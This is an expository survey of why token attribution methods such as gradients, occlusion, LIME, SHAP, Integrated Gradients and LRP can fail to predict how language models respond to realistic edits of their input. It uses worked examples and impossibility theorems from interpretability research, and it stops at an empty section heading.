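# Limits of token attribution for explaining how models behave on realistic counterfactual inputs

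## What a token attribution measures and what readers infer from it

A token attribution explains a single output of a language model by giving each token in the input (a word or word piece) one score for its contribution to that output. Most tools display the scores as a heat map over the text, with stronger colour for higher scores. Developers use these maps to debug models, and auditors use them to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore.

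Such maps have revealed flaws that held-out accuracy missed. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explained a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. For one post, much of the weight fell on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Despite its accuracy, the classifier had little chance of working on text from other sources.

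Readers usually infer more from a token's score than that the word contributed. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people often read the scores causally, expecting a change to a high-scoring token to alter the model's behaviour more than a change to a low-scoring one. A text changed in this way is a counterfactual input, and running the model on it shows what the model would have done instead. Where the causal reading is correct, it lets someone predict the model's behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried.

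The inferences readers draw from token attributions do not always hold. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, describe a question-answering model that had to decide whether two films were both documentaries. The accompanying text called each film a documentary, and the model correctly answered "yes". Two attribution methods gave high scores to "documentary" in both places, so a reader would infer that the model had found the two genres and compared them. Ye and colleagues then replaced one "documentary" with "romance", then the other, then both. The model still answered "yes" in all three cases, although the correct answer was now "no".

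This single example, which Ye and colleagues chose to motivate a larger test, cannot show how often the inference fails. It also does not prove that the attribution methods miscalculated. Each method computes a definite quantity by comparing the real input with particular altered inputs, and none of those altered inputs has to contain "romance".

### How the standard methods compute a score

The output being explained is $F(x)$, for instance the probability of the answer "yes", and the tokens are $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution as a list of contributions $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ relative to a baseline input $x'$, which represents the absence of information. The baseline can be a black picture for images, and people use a row of mask tokens or all-zero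 embeddings for text.

The gradient measures how fast $F$ changes as the embedding of a token moves by a tiny amount. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced saliency maps of this kind for image classifiers. Text versions commonly multiply the gradient by the embedding and add up the result over the embedding's entries $d$:

$$s_i = \sum_d e_{i,d}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{i,d}}$$

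A gradient measures how the output responds to an infinitesimal change in a token's embedding, which is too small a change to turn the token into another word. A gradient can also be zero where a larger change would affect the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although returning $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

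Occlusion removes a token and measures the change:

$$s_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Occlusion also began with images, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), and *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) extended it to words and phrases. For a text of $n$ tokens, the altered inputs are $n$ texts, each with one token missing. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses occlusion as the reference for judging faster methods, since its scores depend only on the model's outputs and not on how the model computes them. Occlusion still requires a choice of how to remove a token. Deleting it shifts everything after it, while replacing it with a mask token keeps the positions but puts a strange symbol in the sentence. Many other methods require the same choice. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert,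 2020) fits 26 of them into one framework, in which they differ by how they remove features, which model behaviour they explain and how they summarise each feature's influence.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, removes many words at once. It draws random subsets of the words in the text, runs the model on each reduced text $z$, and fits a linear model $g$ that predicts the outputs from a list $z'$ of ones and zeros recording which words remain:

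$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - w \cdot z'\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\right)$$

Every altered input is the original text with words removed. The weight $\pi_x$ makes these texts count for more when their distance $D$ from the original is small, and a cap on the number of words keeps the result readable. The fitted coefficient $w_i$ is the score of word $i$. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that this format cannot express some behaviour. For example, no list of present and absent image patches can express that a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro".

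SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly. With $N$ for the set of all tokens and $v(S)$ for the model's expected output when only the tokens in $S$ are known, the score is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

A token's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that token is added, taken over all orders of adding the tokens one at a time. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proves that no other additive scoring method satisfies three conditions together: the scores and a base value must sum to the output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall from one model to another if its contribution grows. Computing the values exactly requires the model's output on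 all $2^n$ subsets of a text's $n$ tokens, from nearly complete to nearly empty, so practical versions use a sample of the subsets. Kernel SHAP fits a regression to the sample, as LIME does, but gives a text with only one token left the same weight as a text with one token missing. Most models cannot accept inputs with gaps, so the user also has to fill the gaps with values drawn from other data or with a fixed reference value.

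Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, follows a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulates gradients along it:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients scores add up exactly to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and on the baseline $x'$. This property is called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 steps along the line from $x'$ to $x$ approximate the integral well, though Sundararajan and colleagues needed up to 1,000 for a translation system. The points on this line are the altered inputs. For text, they are blends of a real embedding and an all-zero one, which are not valid inputs to a text network. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the all-zero baseline is not a valid input either, but they argue that zero is a natural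 limit of unimportance because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, needs no altered text. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed it for image pixels in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and *What is relevant in a text document?* applied it to text classifiers. The procedure takes the output score as a stock of "relevance" and hands it back through the network layer by layer, keeping the total constant. In an ordinary linear layer, each neuron $i$ receives a share in proportion to what it passed forward:

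$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj} + \varepsilon_j}\,R_j$$

Here $W_{ij}$ is the weight from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, and $\varepsilon_j$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply computed quantities by each other in their attention layers, and LRP variants handle these products differently. CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed and passes relevance only through the content they select, whereas AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the two factors. Lundberg and Lee report that LRP is equivalent to another method, DeepLIFT, with every neuron's reference activation set to zero. LRP therefore implicitly compares the network's activations with a reference state that perhaps no text would produce.

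These methods are still used. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares its new scores with gradient times input, a gradient version of SHAP, LIME and occlusion. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to failures of recent models.

A function small enough to work out by hand makes it easy to see how far the methods can diverge. You et al. compute the occlusion and LRP scores for $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the point (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. The other rows use the formulas above, with zero as the baseline.

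| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 12 | 8 | 6 | 26 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Occlusion | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| SHAP | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, computed as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

LIME has no row because its scores depend on the sampling and the weights. Every row is calculated correctly, but a score of 8 for $x_1$ doesn't show that setting $x_1$ to zero removes the entire output. The two LRP rows differ only in where the brackets are placed.

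In their usual text versions, none of the six methods would have run the film model on a sentence containing "romance". SHAP comes closest, because it could draw the name of another genre by chance if it fills gaps with tokens from real documents.

### Use, removal and replacement

A highlight on the word "documentary" can seem to answer three separate questions: whether the model used the word, whether the output would change if the word were removed, and whether it would change if another plausible word replaced it. The answers can differ even for functions of two variables.

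Suppose a model computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$, both inputs equal 1, and the baseline is zero. Removing either input leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both a score of zero, while SHAP gives each a score of one half. The textual equivalent is a document that states a date twice. A model may well use both statements, even though deleting either one doesn't change its output.

Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while SHAP splits it evenly, and they call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". The choice is much less subjective once the reader specifies which change to the input matters. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, but replacing the 3 with a 2 or a 30 leaves it at 1. So $x_2$ should get a high score if the reader cares about removal, and a score of zero if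 the reader cares about modest replacements.

The opposite pattern is also possible. A film model might answer "yes" unless it finds a mismatch between the two genres. Deleting one "documentary" creates no mismatch, so the answer stays "yes", but replacing it with "romance" creates one and changes the answer to "no". Occlusion would score the word near zero even though the model compares the genres correctly.

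Some researchers define "use" explicitly. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trains models to report which information influenced their answers, and counts information as influential only if the answer would change without it. This definition makes use testable, but it counts neither copy of the twice-stated date as used when each is tested separately, because the other copy is still there.

Removing a word often produces an out-of-distribution input, one unlike anything in the model's training, and the response may reflect the oddness of the text more than the loss of the word. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem in 2017 about images with altered pixels. It is worse in reading comprehension, because masking part of a question often leaves nonsense, and as Ye and colleagues remark, nobody has firm expectations about how a model should respond to nonsense. Avoiding deletion is not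 enough for attributions to show reliably what happens when a word is replaced. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, neither a positive nor a zero score from SHAP or Integrated Gradients is enough to determine how the output responds when the feature changes.

### Faithfulness and simulatability

Researchers usually want an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what drives the model's output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. It gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with the model's computation. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be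 the worst kind, because the judge will act on it.

An explanation can help people do their job without being accurate, so testing only its usefulness is unreliable. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show which words mattered to the model.

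Jacovi and Goldberg also describe, without endorsing, an assumption behind heat maps in general that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The film question shows why one might doubt it, since whether two genres match depends on both words. If a model compares them, the effect of changing one depends on the other, and a list of scores for individual words cannot record that interaction.

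They consider perfect faithfulness unattainable, because an explanation simplifies and must therefore be wrong somewhere. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. A method might be faithful enough for film-review sentiment but not for question answering, or for some regions of the input space but not others. Under that proposal, a single counterexample like the documentary case does not discredit a method, but it does raise the question of which tasks and which input changes the method can handle.

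Simulatability gives one way to find out. It is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. In the version that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, people see an input and its explanation and guess what the model did with that input. Ye and colleagues set a harder task, in which the explanation of the original input has to predict whether the model's answer will change on altered inputs that the predictor never sees. (In their tests the best scores for pairs of tokens did better at this than any of the single-token scores.)

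Neither property guarantees the other. LRP can account for the whole output score without enabling a reader to predict the effect of "romance". The statement "this model says yes to everything" would have predicted all four answers in the film example, though it describes none of the computation. Someone who wants to know how a model responds to realistic changes therefore has to test prediction directly. Integrated Gradients was built to divide up a difference from a baseline, so failing to forecast answers about romance films is not a flaw in its mathematics. Readers make such forecasts themselves because they look at the heat map to learn how the model will behave.

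### What readers add to a highlight

Social science gives good reason to expect readers to use a token attribution to predict how the model would behave on other inputs. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. One recurring finding is that people want explanations to build a stable picture of someone or something, which they can then use for prediction and control. Another is that people ask contrastive questions. "Why P?" nearly always means "why P rather than Q?", where Q, the foil, is an outcome the questioner expected but did not get.

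In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. This explains her action to someone who expected her to leave the door closed, but not to someone who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would account for either act. Miller distinguishes the alternative outcome, called a foil, from a counterfactual in the causal sense, where the supposed cause is absent. An ordinary token attribution specifies neither. It scores each token's contribution to an output such as "yes" against a baseline that most readers never see, and readers supply their own contrast. Contrastive attribution fixes the foil by explaining why the model preferred one output over a named alternative, but readers still have to imagine the change to the input.

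*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) builds on Miller's distinction between causal attribution, which describes what led to what, and social attribution, which is the intent people read into it. The paper lists claims that a reader might attach to a highlight, such as that the marked text supports the decision, that it suffices for the decision, or that it contains everything that informed the decision. The highlight looks the same under the first and last of these claims, although the last is far stronger.

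Jacovi and Goldberg's test case is a kind of model in which one component selects some words and a second component makes the prediction from those words alone. The highlight is faithful by construction because the second component sees nothing else. It can still mislead readers, because the first component could determine the answer and encode it in the highlight's position, such as the start of the text for one class and the end for another. To test whether this was possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the highlighting pattern without the words. On film reviews, it recovered the model's decision 69% of the time for one such system and 54% for another, where chance is 50%. They note that nothing prevented the models from exploiting the pattern, but that these results do not prove they did.

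People also misread the scores. Schuff and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each, with the words coloured according to random scores, and asked them to rate how important a given word had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7. Colour was the only information they had about importance, but the 7,500 ratings also varied with word length, sentence length, capitalisation and the emotional charge of the text. Short words got lower ratings than their colour warranted. Replacing the colours with bar charts removed the effect of word length. A better display can therefore prevent some misreadings, but it cannot show which change to the input a score refers to.

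### What makes a counterfactual realistic

A realistic counterfactual is a changed input that could plausibly occur when people use the model. Ye and colleagues contrast it with text that has chunks deleted or meaningless trigger strings inserted, and with the embeddings that Integrated Gradients interpolates between an empty baseline and the real input. They instead change facts in a document or add a sentence that a search component might have retrieved.

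Replacing "documentary" with "romance" keeps the sentence grammatical, but keeping the described world plausible is harder. Ye and colleagues admit in a footnote that their leading example is questionable in this respect, because the films are about smoking and a romance about smoking is unlikely. A model that ignored the edit might have relied on the rest of the description, which still sounded like a documentary. Ruling that out would require rewriting the whole description to fit the new genre, but then many words change at once and it is no longer clear which of them made the difference. Because there is a trade-off between isolating one fact and producing a believable document, realism is a matter of degree.

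Which changes are realistic also depends on where the inputs come from. An extra paragraph on a related subject is common for a system that answers questions from search results. It may never occur for a system that reads a fixed form, where a different number in one box is the more relevant change. Deletion can be realistic too. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work on clinical trials in which the researchers wanted to know what would happen if a trial dropped some of its eligibility criteria, and medical records can arrive with empty fields. Meaningless strings are unrealistic for a tool that only colleagues use, but a public tool should be tested on them if somebody has a motive to send them.

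## What can be proved about attributions and counterfactual behaviour

Two very small models show how a correctly computed attribution can leave a reader unable to predict the effect of an edit. Each model reads descriptions of two films and looks for the word "documentary" in both. The variable $x$ is 1 if the word is present in the first description and 0 if it is absent, and $y$ does the same for the second. One model answers "yes" (an output of 1) only if both words are present, which is the logical function AND. The other answers "yes" if at least one is present, which is OR. As polynomials, the two models are

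$$\text{AND}(x,y) = xy, \qquad \text{OR}(x,y) = x + y - xy$$

The text to be explained contains both words, and the baseline contains neither.

With two words, the Shapley value averages over only two orders. In AND, the word adds nothing if it comes first and adds 1 if it comes second. In OR, it adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. The average is 1/2 in both models. Integrated Gradients follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), on which both variables equal $\alpha$. The derivative with respect to $x$ is $y$ in AND and $1-y$ in OR, so the scores are

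$$\int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac12, \qquad \int_0^1 (1-\alpha)\,d\alpha = \tfrac12$$

The second word gets the same scores because both functions treat the words alike.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Output after deleting one word | 0 | 1 |
| Output after deleting both words | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each word | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Integrated Gradients score of each word | 1/2 | 1/2 |
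| Occlusion score of each word | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees two scores of 1/2 cannot tell whether deleting one word will change the answer. Occlusion distinguishes the two models because it deletes one word at a time. On OR, however, it gives both words a score of zero, as it did with the twice-stated date, even though deleting both changes the answer from "yes" to "no". The plain gradients of the two polynomials at (1, 1) equal the occlusion scores, so they also fail to show the effect of deleting both words on OR.

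The problem is not peculiar to AND and OR. Take any model that treats the two words alike, outputs 0 with neither and 1 with both, and outputs some number $a$ with exactly one. The Shapley value of each word is

$$\tfrac12(a-0) + \tfrac12(1-a) = \tfrac12$$

and Integrated Gradients gives the same result for the corresponding polynomial. The number $a$, which is what the reader wants to know, has dropped out.

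The scores can be even more misleading for a model that compares the films. Suppose it answers "yes" when both descriptions contain the word or neither does. Its output is then 1 on both the input and the baseline. The scores must add up to the difference between these outputs, which is zero, so both methods give each word a score of zero, even though deleting either word changes the answer.

No other choice of two numbers would fully describe AND or OR either. Suppose a reader takes the scores $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ as the amounts that the words add to the output on the empty text. For AND, the errors on the three non-empty texts add up to

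$$|\alpha_1| + |\alpha_2| + |1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2| \ge 1$$

and the total for OR is also at least 1. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study this kind of error in networks that compute their prediction as a sum of one term per feature. When the function to be learned is a sum of two overlapping products of features, they derive a lower bound on the total error over all subsets of features. The bounds they computed grew exponentially with the number of features, whereas terms for suitable groups of features brought the error to zero. In the two-word case, an extra score for the pair, positive for AND and negative for OR, would tell the models apart.

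### The theorem for complete and linear methods

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such failures occur in every sufficiently rich class of models, for a whole family of attribution methods. Two properties define the family. The first is completeness, here in a form that allows a whole distribution $\mu$ of baseline inputs:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

For Integrated Gradients, $\mu$ is usually a single input, and for SHAP it is usually the training data. The second property, linearity, requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score the method would give it if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does the common version of SHAP, which replaces missing features with values drawn independently of the remaining features.

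For a model that is such a sum, the two properties together fix the score of feature $j$:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\,f_j(X_j)$$

The score depends on the output at the feature's current value and on the average output over the baseline. Predicting the effect of a small change in the feature requires the values of $f_j$ near $x_j$, but the formula contains only one of these, $f_j(x_j)$.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader's inference as a hypothesis test. Under the null hypothesis, the output might stay flat while feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. Under the alternative, it might rise. The user looks at the attribution and applies any rule to decide between the two, including rules that toss a coin. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that satisfy the null hypothesis, that the rule accepts it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability,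 over all models that satisfy the alternative, that the rule rejects the null. A user who ignores the attribution and rejects with probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can beat this trade-off:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Any rule that correctly labels each rising model as rising at least 90% of the time must therefore also mislabel some flat model as rising at least 90% of the time.

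The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to take every value in an interval around its present one, and the baseline must put some probability on values in that interval but outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. When the baseline is the training data, one example with such a value is enough. Second, the class of models must include functions that behave as chosen inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, compute piecewise linear functions, and large enough networks can reproduce any such function.

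The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere to give the attribution any chosen value. Suppose the model has one feature, with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and the user asks about values between 0.9 and 1.1. By completeness, the attribution must equal $f(1) - f(0)$. The following three models are linear between the listed points.

| Model near 1 | $f(0)$ | $f(0.9)$ | $f(1)$ | $f(1.1)$ | Score |
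|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | −1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Flat | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Falling | −1 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 1 |

All three have the same output and the same positive score, but increasing the feature has a different effect in each. Changing $f(0)$ to 5 would change every score to −5 without changing the behaviour near 1. When the baseline is a distribution, the proof adjusts the slope of a linear piece outside the neighbourhood until the average output has the required value. With several features, the proof sums one such function per feature, and linearity keeps their scores separate.

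The theorem follows because a flat model and a rising model have the same attribution, so the user's rule rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $h$ for both. Specificity is therefore at most $1-h$ and sensitivity at most $h$. This failure occurs because the score depends on the model's behaviour at a distant baseline. Its cause differs from that of the failure in AND and OR, since the models in this proof contain no interactions.

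The result covers two common uses of attributions. One is recourse, where a rejected loan applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering some feature would help. The other is the search for spurious features, such as a watermark that influences a model's reading of an X-ray. In the clinical-trial work that Bilodeau and colleagues cite, the researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect. That inference can fail. In the film-matching model, both words score zero, but deleting either one changes the answer.

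### Small changes, simple models and trained networks

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently small changes to a feature, the gradient perfectly separates models that barely respond from models that respond clearly, while complete and linear methods still do no better than guessing. The gradient's success follows almost directly from the definition of a derivative. How small the change must be depends on how quickly the gradient itself changes, which cannot be determined from its value at one point.

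Complete and linear methods also fail on models too simple for the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues consider $f(t) = at^n - t$ with $n \ge 2$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution and the present value of $t$ is 1. Their calculation uses a baseline with mean zero and an average $m$ of $t^n$ between 1/2 and 1. The attribution and the slope at 1 are then

$$\phi = a(1-m) - 1, \qquad f'(1) = na - 1$$

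The score and the slope of the output have opposite signs whenever $a$ lies between $1/n$ and $1/(1-m)$, a range that always includes 1/2 to 2. This has a probability of at least 28%. For $n=2$, $m=0.75$ and $a=1$, the score is −0.75 although the slope is 1. A user who relies on the sign of the score will therefore be wrong more than a quarter of the time on average, even though no model was chosen to make the score fail.

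Bilodeau and colleagues then trained and tested ten networks on each of five tabular datasets, including ones on wine and credit approval, and three image datasets. For each of 20 test inputs, they made 20 copies that varied one feature in even steps, up to 10% of its range above and below its original value. The outputs on these copies gave the true answers to two questions: whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

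SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these tests. On tabular data, three methods that are more local sometimes did much better: the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and a form of LIME that adds noise to features instead of deleting them. On images, every method was comparable to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data had learned simpler functions, whose gradients are more informative about nearby inputs.

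These experiments make it harder to dismiss the theorem as a result about unusual functions. The image results are weaker evidence about practical use, because each question was about a small change to a single pixel, which few users would ask about. A word usually contributes much more to a text's meaning than a pixel does to a picture. The SHAP scores for images were also approximations, computed by blocking out groups of pixels.

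### Querying the model repeatedly

Bilodeau and colleagues offer an alternative with a guarantee, which is to run the model on many changed inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in the input, and the user wants to know whether it ever rises from zero to at least $\varepsilon$ while one feature increases by up to $\delta$. The user draws $n$ random values from that range and reports a response if any output is above zero. This test never raises a false alarm, and by their formula its sensitivity is

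$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five runs of the model give a sensitivity of 92%.

The number of queries needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For $p$ features, the fraction in the formula is raised to the power $p$, so with ten features the chance that one random query finds the response falls from 0.4 to about 0.0001. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% then takes roughly 20,000 queries. They also prove that no other way of choosing the queries can do much better in the worst case. The number is this large because the guarantee must cover every combination of changes in a range. Testing one named replacement, such as "romance" for "documentary", takes a single query.

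### Correlated features and retrained models

A different impossibility result concerns what happens to a ranking of features when somebody retrains the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider collinear features, which carry overlapping information. They want a ranking of features by importance to have three properties:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
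- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every retrained version of the model.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features, without ties. (This is unrelated to the completeness of SHAP, which concerns the sum of the scores.)

They prove that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete if, for each pair of collinear features, some version of the model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. A complete ranking must place one of the two features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both versions. The ranking is then unfaithful to the version that scores the features in the opposite order. They checked the four-line proof in the proof assistant Lean.

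The impossibility theorem depends mainly on the assumption that such reversals exist. Caraker and colleagues derive this assumption for features that play symmetric roles in the data, provided that the class of models has no fixed preference between them and training involves chance. Each order is then equally likely. By their own account, the part of the derivation that rules out exact ties is informal, but the theorem does not depend on it.

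High correlation between two features is not enough to make their importance order reverse when a model is retrained. In a breast cancer dataset, the largest perimeter and largest area of cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98, and their order differed in 48% of comparisons between 50 retrained models. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and its order differed in only 2% of comparisons. In Lending Club loan data, a borrower's age and length of credit history were also strongly correlated, but age contributed about three times as much and their order stayed stable. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one correlated pair whose order reversed in more than 10% of retrained models.

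This theorem concerns overall importance across many versions of a model, so it does not show whether the scores of one fixed model predict its response to an edit. For a single model, sorting the features by score is faithful by definition. The theorem matters when someone explains one version and relies on that explanation for the next. Suppose "dull" and "plodding" always occur together in the film reviews used for training. One version may rely on the first word and another on the second, and both will classify ordinary reviews equally well. Replacing only "dull" would then change only the first version's answer.

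Caraker and colleagues propose averaging importance scores over an ensemble of models, which gives symmetric features equal scores. This average describes what a training procedure tends to produce, but the single model in use may respond quite differently to an edit.

In a small test on text, they also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times on film-review sentiment and ranked tokens by how much attention each received. The order was unstable for 14.5% of adjacent token pairs, including "not" and "bad". They call this preliminary evidence and do not claim that their theorem covers attention in transformers.

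Their summary of earlier work wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem is about what a user can infer from methods that have both.

### How far the results reach into text

Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem for continuous inputs. They say the same proof, with more notation, would cover discrete features with more than a few possible values, such as a position in a text, which can hold any of thousands of tokens. A more direct argument applies to methods that only delete or mask words, such as occlusion, LIME and mask-based SHAP. These methods never run the model on text with a replacement word, so they give identical scores to two models that agree on the original text and on every copy with words missing. This holds even if one model answers "no" when "romance"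 replaces "documentary" and the other still answers "yes".

Shapley values can also mislead when features are either present or absent. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that there are logical functions of arbitrarily many variables in which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) checks all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such variables for misleading Shapley values of this kind. Neither paper shows how often trained language models compute such functions.

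One theorem deals directly with token inputs. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove that a single-layer transformer cannot compute a sum of one weight per token, except in trivial cases. Their argument uses a text that repeats the same token. Attention averages over the tokens using weights that add up to 1, and the average of identical items doesn't depend on how many there are. The output therefore stays constant as the text grows, whereas a sum would increase by the token's weight with each repetition. They conclude that one number per token is not enough and propose two: a value for the token's own effect and an importance for its weight relative to other tokens.

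The proof leaves out position encodings, which give a transformer each token's position, although Leemann and colleagues report that practical models with them behaved similarly in experiments. More importantly, the theorem only rules out an exact match on every possible text. An explanation of one document only has to be approximately right for edits of that document, and a sum of token weights might still achieve that for some models and edits.

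The main theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues concerns changes to one feature at a time, while a realistic edit may change many words. The limits it places on attributions still largely apply to such edits, because an appendix extends the theorem to groups of features whose local effects are additive, and non-additive effects are harder to describe with single-feature scores.

A more serious objection is that the theorem concerns worst cases. Its proof only requires the class of models to contain awkward functions, which training may never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues concede that structure from the training data or the learning algorithm could make attributions more useful in practice than their theorem suggests. A language model learns from many related sentences, so its responses to "documentary", to a mask token and to "romance" are unlikely to be independent. If they vary together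 regularly, a score that measures one could help to predict another.

How much structure would be enough is the subject of Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start from a user who knows that a model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its output on one input. An explanation is informative if the functions that fit both the output and the explanation form a less complex set than those that fit the output alone:

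$$R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$$

The measure $R_n$, called Rademacher complexity, is how well the functions in a set can fit random labels on $n$ data points.

On this definition, the gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, since the function can curve sharply right next to the point where the gradient was taken. Limiting the function's steepness does not help by itself. The gradient becomes informative if it also changes slowly from one input to the next, or if the explanation's provider certifies that it stays nearly constant around the input. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for trees of limited depth.

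Günther and colleagues also give an example in which real data occupy only a small part of the input space. SHAP mixes features from different examples, so it evaluates the model outside that part. Changing the model's behaviour on inputs that never occur can then change the SHAP scores without changing any prediction on real data. Text is similar, because few combinations of words and masks are sentences anyone would write. Two models can therefore respond identically to every realistic edit and still have different attributions.

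These results only partly support the reply about helpful structure. Trained models may well be regular enough for attributions to be useful, but the user has to know about that regularity, and an ordinary heat map gives no bound on how fast the gradient changes. Any reduction in complexity also counts as "informative", whether or not it settles what "romance" would do. The negative results, however, do not automatically apply to language. Günther and colleagues work with tabular data, and their proof for deep trees relies on most inputs sharing no feature value with the one being explained, whereas an edited document shares nearly all of its words with the original.

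None of the eight datasets that Bilodeau and colleagues used contains text. They also left categorical features out of their tests, although a word is more like a category than a number on a scale. The proofs show that completeness and linearity alone cannot justify a prediction about an edited text. Only experiments on trained language models can measure how often such predictions fail for those models.

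## Tests that delete words or plant known cues

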